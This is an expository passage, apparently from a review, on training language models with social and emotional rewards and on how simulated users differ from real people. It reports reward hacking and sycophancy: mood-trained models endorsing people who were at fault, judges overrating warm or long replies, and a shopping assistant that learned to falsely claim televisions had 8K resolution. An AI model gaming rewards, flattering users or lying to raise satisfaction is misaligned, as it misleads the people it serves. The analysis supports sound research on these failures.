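Sotopia-RL (Yu et al., 2025) addresses the problem that a single score for an episode gives little information about any particular remark. Donovan, who wanted his friend Noah to watch a comedy, scored 9 on his goal. Suppose he greeted Noah, argued for the film, made fun of Noah's taste and then offered to buy him tea. If every remark receives the 9, training reinforces the mockery as strongly as the offer of tea. Likewise, when one clumsy remark makes an episode fail, the good remarks receive the same low score. These errors would average out over enough episodes, but that takes a great deal of data.

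Yu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much every utterance had contributed. For one utterance, the reward label is

r = G × A

where G is the score for the whole episode and A, between 0 and 1, is that utterance's share of the credit. The instructions describe a scale from 0 for no effect to 3 for a major one. If Donovan's four remarks get 0, 2, 0 and 3, and dividing by 3 gives A, their labels are 0, 6, 0 and 9. The shares don't have to sum to 1, so two remarks can both earn full credit.

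The researchers repeated this for the relationship and for knowledge gained, rescaled each set of labels to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the three:

r = (r_goal + r_relationship + r_knowledge) / 3

These labels rely on hindsight, which isn't available during a conversation, so the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict an utterance's label from the conversation up to and including that utterance. Training minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and the label, which pushes the model toward the average label for similar situations. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, because a blind guess that happens to suit one partner's hidden goal gets a high label in that episode but should get low ones in others.

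Training then went as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, imitated conversations that GPT-4o had held with itself.
2. At a given point in a conversation, the model wrote 16 alternative replies.
3. The reward model scored each reply.
4. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compared each score with the rest of the group and made the better replies more probable.

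The quantity that GRPO uses for reply i is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best has an advantage of about 1.34 and the worst about −1.34. The update doesn't require a partner to answer any of these replies. The partner's reaction affects it only through the reward model's estimate of how well such a remark tends to be received.

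Both parts of the design raised the scores. On the hard scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as partner and GPT-4o as judge, the starting model scored 6.76 on goals. Giving every utterance the same reward lowered this to 5.61. Crediting only the most important utterance, or dividing a fixed total among all of them, left it about the same, at 6.64 and 6.74. Crediting each utterance independently raised it to 7.21, and adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised it to 7.81. The gain disappeared when GPT-4o labeled utterances without seeing the rest of the conversation, with a final score of 6.69. Four people who labeled utterances in 20 episodes agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.77.

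A more serious problem is that the labeling instructions for the goal define an utterance as effective if the other agent responds positively, and ineffective if the response is negative or neutral. Ruth's friend says he can't support hiding the money, and she replies, "Fine." Under this rule, his remark should get a low label because she responded coldly, even if his goal is to protect her savings. If a simulated partner responded too warmly to flattery, the labels would overrate flattering remarks.

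### Other partners, other judges and human raters

Yu and colleagues looked for signs of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. They first replaced the partner, keeping GPT-4o as the judge. These are goal scores on the hard scenarios:

| Partner | Imitation-trained model | After Sotopia-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained model | 6.76 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
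| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.71 | 0.17 |

With Claude as the partner, the goal improvement was positive but close to zero, and the average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. A developer who tested only with GPT-4o would have expected nearly nine times the goal improvement seen with Claude. The paper still describes the improvement as consistent and concludes that there is no reward hacking.

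Replacing the judge made less difference. Five language models each scored the trained model higher than the starting one, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. The training is therefore unlikely to have exploited a quirk specific to GPT-4o, but it could have exploited a preference that all five share, such as one for long, considerate-sounding replies.

With training, the model's average utterance grew from 37 words to 77, while people in the original SOTOPIA experiments used about 17. Its conversations lasted 19.6 turns on average, close to SOTOPIA's usual limit of 20, so few of them can have ended naturally before the limit. Yu and colleagues present both figures as evidence of sustained engagement and richer contributions, but a person talking with the model might well disagree.

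The project's in-house raters, who didn't know which model was which, confirmed some of the gain. They rated 28 conversations per model and gave average goal scores of 5.41 to a model trained by the SOTOPIA-π method, 5.80 to one trained only on the goal reward, and 5.89 to the full Sotopia-RL model. GPT-4o's scores for the same three models were 6.84, 7.21 and 7.81. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards thus raised the goal score by 0.60 points in GPT-4o's ratings but by only 0.09 in the human ratings, which is too small to rely on. GPT-4o's averages match those for the full set of 140 hard episodes, so the different sample may explain some of the discrepancy.

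Unlike in SOTOPIA-π, the judge's scores correlated most strongly with human scores for the model with the most elaborate training, even though the judge seems to have overstated that model's improvement.

Yu and colleagues also argue that their model did more than copy GPT-4o's abilities, because it outscored GPT-4o by 7.17 to 6.97 in the main comparison and a copy could at best have matched it. But GPT-4o also wrote the reward labels and judged the comparison. A model trained on GPT-4o's judgments of what makes a good remark can outscore GPT-4o without being better at handling people.

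These in-simulation scores show that training changed how the models behave, that the change carried over to scenarios they hadn't trained on, and that several other models rated the result more highly. Human raters who read the transcripts also saw part of the improvement. No person talked to the trained models in any of these tests, so every reaction the models got came from another language model.

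### Thinking longer and negotiating better

Two other methods keep the social goal but change how the model pursues it. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) lets the model reason privately at one of four depths before it speaks. At the shallowest, it just answers. At the second, it considers what the other party wants and what tone to take. At the third, it also reviews the history and picks a strategy. At the deepest, it imagines how several strategies would play out. The training algorithm, AMPO, extends GRPO by also comparing the average reward at each depth, and it favors the shorter option when rewards are equal.

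The trained model used the deepest mode in 53% of the first four turns and mostly simpler ones near the end. With GPT-4o as partner and judge, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.50 on the hard goals, somewhat above Sotopia-RL, but it generated about 650 tokens (word fragments) per turn. In early trials its answers had grown longer without the strategy improving, so the researchers added a penalty for length. Removing the penalty lowered the goal score from 7.85 to 7.56 when the model played against itself. This casts some doubt on whether Sotopia-RL's long utterances are a strength. Three annotators also preferred AMPO's results on goals, relationships and material benefits, though they only read and compared transcripts.

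In *SOTOPIA-Ω*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) improved the conversations that the model imitates. They noticed that when GPT-4 plays both characters, goal scores stop rising after about six turns because each character keeps restating its position. So they gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, a procedure from negotiation theory for the difficult cases. Each character states its interests and how much each one matters, estimates the other's, makes a proposal, then revises or accepts. In easier cases, they told the model only to consider the other character's point of view, or gave it no instructions. Mistral-7B trained on these conversations scored 6.31 on the hard goals with GPT-3.5 as partner, compared with 5.34 for SOTOPIA-π and 5.92 for GPT-4.

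This recipe shares a little of the single author's problem. The speakers are separate, but both follow a procedure that begins with them stating their interests openly. Someone selling a chair to a stranger has good reason not to do that, and Ruth may not know what her interests are.

The preliminary experiments in the same paper also show that the goal score reflects little of a conversation. Some agents repeated themselves almost word for word, and others wandered off the subject after two exchanges. Neither problem lowered their goal scores, and a few such episodes got full marks. A developer looking only at the goal score would miss behavior that would be hard to bear in a friend, such as saying the same soothing sentence five times. Zhang and colleagues therefore added two measures, one for repetition and one for relevance to the goal.

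### Rewarding the relationship itself

Yu and colleagues trained one model on the relationship reward alone. On the hard scenarios, it scored 7.24 for goals, about the same as the 7.21 of the model trained on goals alone. Its relationship score was much higher, at 3.61 against 2.49. Across all 90 scenarios, it scored higher on both. Training on relationships instead of goals therefore doesn't seem to lower goal scores in SOTOPIA. One reason may be that most of these goals require the other party's consent, which is easier to get from someone who likes you.

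Models trained on three mixtures that gave extra weight to one of the rewards all did worse on goals than the model trained on the equal mixture, scoring 7.05 to 7.41 compared with 7.81. They also gave away more secrets over the full set of scenarios, scoring between −0.74 and −1.31 compared with −0.61. Keeping secrets was not part of any of these rewards.

The relationship scores look suspiciously high. The model trained only on relationships averaged 3.95 over all 90 scenarios, on a scale where an ordinary agreement should earn at most 1. If the scores are accurate, the model brought nearly everyone it met, including customers at a yard sale, most of the way to lifelong friendship within 20 turns. GPT-4o may have been scoring warmth of tone instead. Human raters checked only the goals in this project, so nobody knows how much closer a person would have judged these characters to be.

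## Training on a simulated user's feelings

The judge in SOTOPIA takes no part in the encounter it evaluates. Developers can instead have the simulated partner track its own feelings and use those as the reward. Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, built such a partner. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a test called SAGE, and *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) then turned the test into a training environment.

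### A mood from 0 to 100

Each simulated user in SAGE has a persona, a background story, a stated goal and a hidden intention. The persona includes age, occupation, habits and manner of speaking. The stated goal is a heart-to-heart talk. The hidden intention is one of eight, such as wanting attentive listening, useful advice, or agreement that they are not at fault. The user may hint at this intention but not reveal it. The background story also lists the kinds of reply that will raise or lower the user's mood, so a language model has determined much of the user's reaction before the conversation begins.

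After each reply, the language model playing the user takes two steps:

1. It works out what the reply was meant to express, whether this fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then gives a change in mood between −10 and +10.
2. It adds the change to the current score and writes an answer in the resulting mood.

A user who reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye, and one whose score gets very low breaks off. In training, the reward is

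r = e / 100

where e is the score when the conversation ends.

Suppose a simulated technician named Owen starts with an emotion score of 50. A colleague has presented Owen's report as his own, and Owen's hidden intention is to be listened to. The trained model gives him three tips for talking to his manager. Owen feels brushed off, his score drops by 7 to 43, and he answers that he has tried all that. The model apologizes for rushing to fix things and says it must have been hard to sit through that meeting in silence. Owen's score rises by 9 to 52, and he describes the meeting. The model asks what he wishes he had said, and his score rises by 8 to 60. It is 66 when the conversation ends. The reward is 0.66, and it applies equally to the unwelcome tips and the apology. If Owen's hidden intention had been to get advice, the tips might have raised his score. The model can't see the intention,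 so it has to infer what he wants from his reactions.

### From 13 to 79

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model that Sotopia-RL started from, on 500 such scenarios. Conversations lasted at most 10 turns, although an appendix lists the limit as 8. They told the model that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. The best version wrote its thoughts before each reply and was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

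On the Sentient Benchmark, a set of 100 new scenarios of the same kind, this version raised the average final mood from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the share that reached 100 rose from 2% to 42%. The PPO version without the written thoughts reached only 61.7. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 at the time. In casual chat, which was not part of the training, the best version's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. Its results in mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points.

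By default, DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, played the user both in training and in these tests. The rise to 79.2 therefore shows that the model learned to please DeepSeek-V3 in new situations, but not how much of that skill would carry over to a different partner.

The simulated users' moods in the SAGE experiments depended on which model played them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had ten models talk to users played by DeepSeek-V3, and then to users played by three other models. The average mood was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and between 58.3 and 64.8 with the others. GPT-4o gave the highest scores, and spot checks showed that it rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" The ranking of the ten models changed little, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between simulators. This supports using SAGE to compare existing models, but it is weaker support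 for using it in training, because a model in training can learn to repeat whatever its particular simulator overvalues.

### A milder user and a harder one

Wang, Ma and colleagues also built a more demanding user. It kept its intention strictly hidden, and its mood improved only when a reply addressed that intention. The standard user might respond well to general encouragement even if it wanted something else. When the team gave both users the same replies, the standard user's mood rose after 52.4% of them and the demanding user's after 33.1%.

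Training with the demanding user produced worse models, even when the demanding user was also the one in the test:

| Version and test user | Trained with the standard user | Trained with the demanding user |
|---|---|---|
| With written thoughts, standard user | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| With written thoughts, demanding user | 59.6 | 44.7 |
| Without written thoughts, standard user | 61.7 | 19.8 |
| Without written thoughts, demanding user | 47.7 | 25.9 |

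The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too few successes to learn from. That is plausible, and it means that training with a more reserved user isn't automatically better, even if many real people are reserved. But the best model lost about 20 points when it moved from the standard user to the demanding one, even though DeepSeek-V3 played both. Some of what it had learned evidently depended on the user being easy to please.

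The content of its replies supports the same conclusion. During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare, even though 250 of the 500 training users wanted advice, a critical analysis, an explanation of other people's behavior, or help with reflecting on themselves. Wang, Ma and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and they note that the little advice the best model gave was better received by the end. But the same pattern would appear if warm praise worked on nearly every simulated user, whatever that user wanted.

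### What "verifiable" means here

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The word "verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with the known result or run the code. Wang, Ma and colleagues apply it to mood scores because the simulator derives each score through fixed steps from the persona, the conversation and the user's goals, and records its reasons, so a developer can look up why Owen lost 7 points. But Owen doesn't exist, so no fact about his feelings could make 7 right and 2 wrong. Getting the same number on a second run would show that the simulator is consistent, but a biased simulator can also be consistent.

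By contrast, *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on AI companionship, calls the problem non-verifiable. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does too, arguing that there is no single correct supportive reply.

The Tencent researchers rely on SAGE's validation to justify the scores. The simulated users' final moods correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of relationships, especially in counseling. The questionnaire covers empathy, respect, sincerity and whether the helper's regard is unconditional. Moods also correlated at 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally close the conversations were.

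DeepSeek-V3 supplied both sets of ratings behind these figures, although they sound like a comparison with human psychology. The model generated the simulated users' inner thoughts and mood scores, and it also rated how well those thoughts fit the inventory's 12 statements. The correlation therefore shows mainly that the model's descriptions of feelings agree with its own mood scores.

In a small but more informative check, four annotators read 100 moments from conversations, with the same information the simulator had, and said whether the user's mood should go up or down. The simulator's answer matched an annotator's 85% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 therefore seems able to predict which way a described character's mood would plausibly move. The annotators did not estimate how much the mood should change, and they were judging a described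 character rather than reporting their own feelings. The check also came before RLVER, so it did not include replies from a model trained to raise the score.

### Comparing users who want the same thing

A reward based on satisfaction is difficult to train on when users want different things. *PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a project by Amazon and the University of Wisconsin, addresses this by changing how training compares scores. Its environment resembles SAGE. The 128 training personas are divided into groups of four that share a hidden preference but differ in temperament and situation. After at most eight rounds, a judge scores how well the conversation satisfied that preference, from 0 to 1.

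Ordinary GRPO, as in Sotopia-RL, divides each attempt's lead over the average by the standard deviation of a few attempts at the same conversation. PB-GRPO still subtracts each user's own average, but it divides by a standard deviation calculated over all users with the same preference:

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the score of one conversation, μ is the average for that user, and σ is the typical distance from their own averages across the whole group.

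Suppose Ana and Ben both want to be listened to, and the model talks to each of them four times. Ana's scores are 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32, and Ben's are 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. Ana's best conversation beats her average by 0.02, which could easily be noise in the judge's scoring, and Ben's beats his by 0.30. GRPO divides the first by 0.014 and the second by 0.224, so the advantages are 1.41 and 1.34, and the trivial difference counts slightly more than the large one. PB-GRPO divides both by

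σ = √((0.0008 + 0.2000) / 8) ≈ 0.158

where 0.0008 and 0.2000 are the sums of Ana's and Ben's squared distances from their averages. The advantages become 0.13 and 1.89.

On 100 new personas, the model trained this way scored above 0.70 in 64% of conversations, compared with 55% for ordinary GRPO and 39% for a method that pools scores over all users regardless of preference. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 filled out the personas, played the users and judged the conversations. Wang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that no person has validated its scores.

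The grouping helps the model satisfy a preference, whatever that preference is. If one group consisted of people who want to be told they are right when they are wrong, the method would help the model satisfy them too.

### Where a partner's mood can carry a norm

Some relational norms are largely about how the other person feels, and a mood score is a sensible guide for these. One of the personas in PB-GRPO is Yining, a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to acknowledge that she has been trying hard. If the assistant responds with advice or examples of other successful designers, her answers get shorter and she withdraws. She would never say outright that she felt judged, so the model has to learn to recognize it from her withdrawal, as a good friend would.

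Similarly, whether an apology has helped depends largely on whether the injured person feels better, which that person can judge better than a rater reading a transcript. Owen's score fell when the model hurried him and recovered when it apologized. A model trained on many such episodes should become quicker to detect that it has hurt someone, provided that its simulated partners don't feel better just because it says "sorry."

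### Where good conduct lowers it

The score penalizes candor when the user doesn't want to hear the truth. Suppose Ruth's hidden intention is to hear that she is not at fault, and her score starts at 50. If the model tells her twice that her plan is fine, her score might rise by 8 each time and end at 66. If the model says it can't support hiding the money and then asks about the truck's accounts, her score might fall by 9, recover by 3 and end at 44. The rewards are 0.66 and 0.44. The simulator is working correctly, because Ruth's background story would list criticism among the things that lower her mood.

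If Ruth's hidden intention were instead to reflect on her own conduct, the same remark would relieve her and her score would rise. Her approval would then be a good guide to whether the model was candid, because she wants candor. In general, a partner's mood indicates whether the model followed a norm only to the extent that the partner already wants to be treated according to that norm.

Discouraging dependence is harder to reward. If a user writes to a companion app every evening and has stopped calling her sister, a caring friend in the app's place might keep tonight's conversation short and suggest that she call her sister. SAGE's instructions define the score as a combination of mood (whether the character enjoys the conversation) and participation (whether the character is engaged in it), so suggesting that she talk to someone else could lower both. The model gains nothing by dragging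 out a conversation that has gone well, because the user leaves when the score reaches 100. But no episode covers what happens afterward, so the score can't reflect whether she calls her sister or returns to the app the next evening.

Training on a user's feelings can also conflict with professional duties. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of simulated emergency care, warns that training for user satisfaction may teach a model to violate clinical guidelines when patients want something the evidence doesn't support. A doctor who declines to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, for example, has to accept that the patient may be disappointed. SAGE's scenarios focus on support from friends, family and peers, and exclude professional counseling, but a model trained to please users in those scenarios may later act as a doctor or tutor.

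### What happens to honesty

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested the problem of candor directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in RLVER's environment, with a newer Qwen model playing the users, and varied only the share of users who privately wanted validation. They put RLVER's own share at 24.6%, which matches the 66 users who want to be told they are not at fault plus the 57 who want praise for something they did.

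They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had found half of these posters at fault. A model's reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

The untrained model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without any validation-seeking users, the figure was still 34% to 36%. It rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of such users in the training mix, depending on which language model judged the replies. The model also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault.

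This could mean that the models had become worse at telling who was at fault, or that they still could tell and had become readier to endorse anyone. Signal detection theory separates these with two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of endorsements among posters not at fault, F is the share among those at fault, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. d′ measures how differently the model treats the two groups, and c measures how reluctant it is to endorse anyone. For the untrained model, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation seekers from none to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, by 0.12. These changes correspond to endorsing roughly 79% of posters not at fault, up from 61%, and 50% of those at fault, up from 34%.

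Including validation seekers in training raised the model's endorsement of posters who were at fault by 12.7 points when the posters made no request. The increase was nearly as large, at 11.1 points, when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. The model could not see during training which users wanted validation, so it became more agreeable with everyone. When the researchers revealed the users' goals, it instead learned to endorse nearly all validation seekers, whether or not they were at fault.

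Several standard tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change. Compared with their starting model, the published RLVER models, which the Tencent researchers trained, also more often endorsed posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The increase was 3 to 6 points for the GRPO version without written thoughts. This comparison is less conclusive than the controlled experiment, which itself covers mainly one small model and relies on Reddit users' verdicts to decide who was at fault. Still, rewarding mood did not make the model excuse people when none of the simulated users sought validation, so the change depended on what those users wanted.

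### Waiting before asking

One reply to these objections is that the partner judges too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback that simulated customers gave only after learning how their purchase had turned out. They measured the real benefit to each customer, which was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

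When feedback came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. One assistant learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution. When feedback came after the simulated purchase, both satisfaction and benefit rose. Waiting until after the purchase works because the assistant can raise a customer's expectations but can't change the simulated television's actual features.

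For Ruth, this would mean simulating the following month and then asking her. But the shopping simulation had a table of each product's features, and no such table exists for a marriage or a food truck, so a language model would have to invent what happened. If it tended to write happy endings, cheerful approval would look wise in hindsight. Even with realistic endings, her verdict would depend partly on luck.

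A shorter delay can help within a single conversation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, criticize RLVER for reducing a whole dialogue to one number. Their judge keeps three figures for what the user still needs in the way of understanding, emotional warmth and active help. The distance from full satisfaction is

φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

and each reply earns the amount by which it shortens this distance. Training combines that immediate reward with the sum of the rewards from that reply to the end of the conversation. Suppose a candid remark increases the distance from 5 to 6 and the next reply reduces it to 3. The remark earns −1 by itself, but without discounting, the sum from that point on is −1 + 3 = 2, so it gets some credit for the progress that followed. This helps with a hard truth that the user comes to accept before leaving. The aim is still a user whose needs the judge considers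 met, so a Ruth who stays angry until the end would count against the remark.

### Adding rules to the reward

Developers can also add a term to the reward that doesn't depend on the simulated user's mood. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) combines short-term positive emotion with success at the user's task, such as a completed booking, so a pleasant conversation that fails at the task loses part of its reward. This is easier when people agree on what counts as success, and friendship has no obvious equivalent of a completed booking.

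Written criteria can be more flexible. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* proposes criteria whose importance changes during the conversation, since a person may need reassurance at the start, understanding later and practical guidance at the end. *PEER* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) also scores the reasoning behind a reply, including how the model read the person's emotions and which strategy it chose. Either design could train a model to follow a norm that the user dislikes, but only if someone writes that norm into the criteria. Adding more scores isn't enough, because a reply that tells Ruth what she wants to hear could do well on both of the rewards in *Echo-N1*, one for empathy and one for humanlike style.

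A rule can also miss its target. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for mirroring the user's emotions:

R = R_helpful − λ × max(0, s − τ)

where s is the emotional similarity between the user's message and the reply. The suggested values, which are only a theoretical starting point, are λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, so a similarity of 0.8 costs 0.05. The penalty would discourage a model from matching Ruth's excitement. It would not touch a calm reply telling her that hiding the money is perfectly reasonable, and it might punish one that shares a grieving person's sadness.

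Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried a more direct rule, penalizing endorsement in RLVER's environment, but the results varied between training runs. One version, which applied to users who wanted reflection or analysis, lowered endorsement in some runs and raised it in another. A second version, which depended on whether the user was at fault, removed endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and failed in a third. The researchers don't offer either version as a solution. They suggest auditing the mix of simulated users and possibly adding some who reward being challenged. Developers would still have to decide how many such users to include and which challenges those users should welcome.

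## Comparisons of simulated users with real people

A mood score from a simulated user describes a character a language model is playing. To find out whether people would behave like that character, researchers have to put people in the same situation. They have done this mostly in customer service, tutoring, writing and programming, and less often with patients and others seeking help. Simulated users were more cooperative than people in nearly all of these comparisons, but the size of the difference depended on the task and on which people took part.

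### The same customers, played by people and by models

Zhou and colleagues used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents built from language models that can look up and change a company's records. Each task describes a customer who wants something, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and the agent has to arrange it within the company's policies. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States to do so instead. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so it could not account for differences between the human and simulated customers.

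After each conversation, the participants answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and humanlike it was, how smoothly the conversation went, and whether they would use the agent again. Language models filled in the same survey.

### The User-Sim Index

The study condenses these comparisons into the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe the customer's behavior:

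- Communication style covers matters such as politeness and the length of messages.
- Information pattern is about how much the customer reveals at once.
- Clarification includes questions, hedging and pushback such as "are you sure?"
- Error reaction covers emotional language, accusations and changes of approach.

A program counts these behaviors using word lists and text patterns. For each one, the researchers calculate a Dice coefficient:

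Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, and people did so in 15.3% of theirs. Its score for politeness is therefore

100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48

Turns of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The score depends on the ratio between the two figures, so a simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 67 whether the figures are 2% and 1% or 60% and 30%. Rare behavior such as an angry outburst can therefore affect the index as much as common behavior, though its frequency is harder to estimate from a few hundred conversations.

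The fifth score compares outcomes. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap at each level between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, and average the gaps, weighting each by its number of tasks. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The sixth score uses the mean absolute error (MAE) between the model's and the participants' survey answers. With D₁ to D₄ for the behavior scores, the index is

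USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)) / 6

The groups of people don't match each other perfectly either. Comparing them gives a score of 92.7, a practical ceiling for the simulators. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
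| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.9 | 68.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 | 76.1 | 88.6 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 46.9 |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches people on outcomes as closely as the groups of people match each other, but it is far from them on style and error reaction. An agent can apparently succeed about as often with simulated customers as with real ones even when the two behave quite differently. Of the six scores, error reaction is the most relevant to relational behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, which played the users in PB-GRPO, scored only 43.3 on it, while DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of the model behind RLVER's users,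 scored 87.6. These scores are for customer service, however, and a good match there may not carry over to heart-to-heart talks.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. HumanLM-opinion, which scored lowest, is one of four models that their developers trained specifically to imitate people or play users.

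### Customers who make it easy

The conversations illustrate the lower scores. A person returning an air purifier wrote just a name and zip code when the agent asked for them, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent brought up a reservation the customer didn't mean. The human customer answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to add bags to another one.

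People also made accusations more often, while GPT-4o was more likely to change its approach, doing so in 19.1% of turns compared with 8.4% for people. These figures don't quite measure how customers respond to mistakes, because the program counts matching words in all turns, including those where the agent made no mistake.

The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was 77.8% with the most favorable simulator and 63.6% with human customers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded less often with the specialized simulators than with people, but they attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

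Some of the gap may come from participants having to follow instructions. A participant who overlooks a line can make the agent fail, but a real customer doesn't have to remember somebody else's wishes. The success test also requires the final database to match one expected state exactly. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test, and a failure or only a partial success in a third of those that passed. The 14-point difference in success is therefore weaker evidence of excessive cooperation than the differences in what the customers wrote.

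The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations for poor role-playing and careless survey answers, and kept only those that passed. One researcher checked 51 conversations by hand and accepted 40, and GPT-5 rejected 6 of those 40. The screening could have removed participants who behaved oddly but sincerely, which would make the participants' behavior look more uniform than it was.

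### More generous ratings

The survey answers also differed. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. When it rated the same conversations as the participants, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than they did on being humanlike (on a three-point scale) and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again (on a five-point scale). Its overall performance score was higher by 18% of the scale, but its task completion score was 0.15 points lower. Some of the higher ratings may come from reading the conversations instead of having them, since GPT-5.1 didn't have to wait for the agent or repeat an order number.

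Generous ratings are not necessarily harmful in training. In GRPO, an extra 0.8 points for every attempt simply cancels out:

(r + 0.8) − (mean + 0.8) = r − mean

A model judge does harm when it overrates some kinds of reply more than others. The average gap between its ratings and people's isn't enough to tell whether it does this, but the difference between the results for humanlikeness and task completion suggests that it does.

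### Asking the simulator to be difficult

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator what it is getting wrong. The team wrote a prompt asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and become frustrated after errors. They tried it on 50 tasks:

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
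| Share of words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns with emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a change of approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| ECE | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the sharing of information moved toward the human figures, but uncertainty moved past them, and the simulator used less emotional language after being told to show frustration. With rates this low, that drop may be chance, but there was no sign of the increase the prompt was meant to produce. The index fell by more than six points. The result shows that correcting several habits at once is difficult, even for researchers who have measured them, though one prompt for one model doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

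### Which people?

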